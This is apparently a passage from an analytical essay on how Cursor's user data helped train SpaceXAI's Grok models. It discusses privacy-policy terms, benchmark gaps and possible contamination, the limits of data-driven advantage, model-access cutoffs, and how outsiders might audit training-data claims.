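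A programmer who read Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory, as it stood in February 2026, would hardly have expected their work to help train Grok 4.5. In that listing, Cursor promised that data from people with Privacy Mode off was "never for third-party training". Cursor can argue that Grok was partly its own model because it trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, and its June overview did allow it to train its own models on user data. The companies don't explain in the model card how they anonymised the data, when they collected it or which users it came from. If they followed Cursor's rules, none of it came from people with Privacy Mode on.

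Sharing has become easier since the purchase. Cursor's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with affiliates, including any company that controls it, as long as they follow the same policy. Privacy Mode still applies. Open Terms Archive's *Starlink allows third party collaborators to use personal information globally* reports that the new owner, SpaceX, changed the privacy policy of its internet service to permit training AI on customers' personal information.

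### What the data did for Grok

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports more supplemental training on Cursor data and gives the best public evidence of what the collaboration achieved. Grok 4.6 led on Cursor's own benchmark but on none of the five other coding benchmarks in the card:

| Coding benchmark | Who ran it | Grok 4.6 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | 70.8% | Below Grok 4.6 |
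| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 61.3% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | 56.4% | 63.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | 67.0% | 74.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Abundant AI | 31.9% | 50.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | 26.0% | 43.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

Some of these gaps may reflect effort settings, since most rivals ran at maximum effort and Grok usually didn't. But the pattern is consistent with Grok having learned Cursor's kind of work especially well. That would benefit Cursor's users even if it didn't carry over to other coding tasks.

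Contamination is another possible explanation. Cursor had left CursorBench out of its results for Grok 4.5 because the accidental snapshot of its codebase gave that model an advantage of unknown size. xAI confirms in its training summary that Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's weights, so the newer model may have kept what Grok 4.5 learned from the snapshot, even if the snapshot was removed from later training data. Cursor was working on a larger update to the benchmark, and outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage was left by version 3.2.

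The next model avoids some of this difficulty, because SpaceXAI and Cursor built it on a new, larger base. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that it scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. If Cursor's data gave Grok a decisive advantage, it should have been easiest to see on Cursor's own benchmark. Still, Grok might have scored lower without the data, and Anthropic also has plenty of coding data from Claude Code. As with Tencent's feedback, isolating the contribution of Cursor's data would require a comparison model trained without it, and the companies have published no such test.

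### Whether usage data creates a lasting lead

Semafor argued in June 2026 that Cursor's data would help SpaceX mount formidable competition to Anthropic and OpenAI. The general argument is that a product with more users collects more data, which improves its model, which attracts more users. How strong is this loop? Suppose that 1% more usage data improves a model's quality by b%, and that 1% better quality brings a% more users. An initial 1% gain in users then leads to a further gain of ab%, then (ab)²%, and so on. If ab is less than 1, the total gain in per cent is

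1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

With a = 2 and b = 0.1, the total gain is 1.25%, a quarter more than the first gain, and each round of the loop adds less than the one before. The total grows without limit, leaving rivals further behind, only if ab is at least 1. Nobody has published reliable estimates of a or b for a frontier model.

Once a company already has a lot of data, b is probably small, because each additional example reduces errors by less. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves the rate of a certain kind of error. Going from one million examples to ten million might cut the rate from 8% to 4%, and going to 100 million would then cut it only to 2%. The second step requires ten times as many additional examples for half the improvement. Large companies still have an advantage in finding rare faults, because a product with few users may go months without one occurring.

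Live data is also harder to copy than an archive. Cursor's training on user feedback requires reactions to its current model, so a competitor couldn't catch up by buying last year's logs. For the same reason, Cursor would quickly lose its advantage if its users left.

Users can also leave, since most code is in ordinary files that any editor can open. When users switch easily, *a* is large, which strengthens the loop for whoever has the best model but also lets a competitor with a better one take the users and their data. Cursor is especially exposed because many of its customers use it to reach other companies' models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would supply no new models to Cursor and proposed to end access to existing ones on 12 November. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't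 be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It also had a commercial reason, since it competes with SpaceX. Anthropic had cut off another coding company, Windsurf, in June 2025 when OpenAI was expected to buy it. In both cases, a model developer withdrew models that helped to attract users because a rival had bought, or was expected to buy, the company that collected the usage data.

Developers without Cursor's users can improve their models in other ways. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, then added a large dataset of code and its usual simulated training. Cursor found it worthwhile to start from another developer's model even though it had an enormous supply of usage data. Kimi K3, a later model in the same series, scored 69% on DeepSWE 1.1, slightly above Grok 4.6. Open-weight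 developers can use synthetic tasks, public code, paid experts and any feedback from their own products.

xAI's own history is a further warning against assuming that exclusive data is enough. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) points out that real-time data from the social network X and huge computing resources had not produced models that could compete at the frontier. Posts on X are less useful for training a programmer's assistant than a record of programmers at work, so the comparison isn't exact. But even the companies' own accounts stress other advantages. SpaceX's prospectus does describe a self-reinforcing loop, but one that starts with cheaper computing and not with data. When Cursor announced that the purchase was complete, it emphasised access to SpaceX's processors.

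### What outsiders can check

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but only Cursor can check how often programmers kept Composer's edits, and only Tencent can check its product success rates. A company can choose a favourable week, measure or group of users without outsiders knowing. Even an honest company may make a mistake that outsiders lack the data to find. The accidental snapshot in Grok 4.5's training data became public only because Cursor disclosed it.

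Official disclosures give limited information about usage data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a model on. In its first summary for Grok 4.5, published on 8 July 2026, xAI ticked the boxes for data from users of the model and of xAI's other products, but described only interactions with Grok and didn't mention Cursor. The version of 12 August names Cursor data, but as an addition for Grok 4.6. The model card and Cursor's announcement both confirm that Grok 4.5 had already trained on Cursor data, which neither summary discloses. The summaries also give only a broad size category for all text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", so readers can't calculate Cursor's share.

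Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI developers' transparency, gives xAI a zero on whether it names the five products that supply most of the usage data for a model. Naming the products would let users find out where their work had gone, but it wouldn't show whether the data had improved anything.

Outsiders need access to a developer's results to check them. One possible model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. A similar arrangement for AI developers could let an auditor work inside the company's systems, confirm that it had assigned users to an A/B test at random, recalculate the results and publish only the totals. Customers' code would not leave those systems. The auditor would still depend on the company to record the right data, and would need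 enough independence to publish results unfavorable to the company.

Users can also share their conversations, as WildChat's users did. ShareLM, a browser extension from Don-Yehiya and other researchers, lets people donate their conversations with various models. Such collections let several teams test the same claim on the same data, and give small developers some of the evidence that large ones have. But once conversations are public, they can end up in training data, so they make poor tests of later models. Donated conversations also leave out much of the professional work that business terms keep from developers, because a programmer at a bank, for example, has no right to donate the bank's code.
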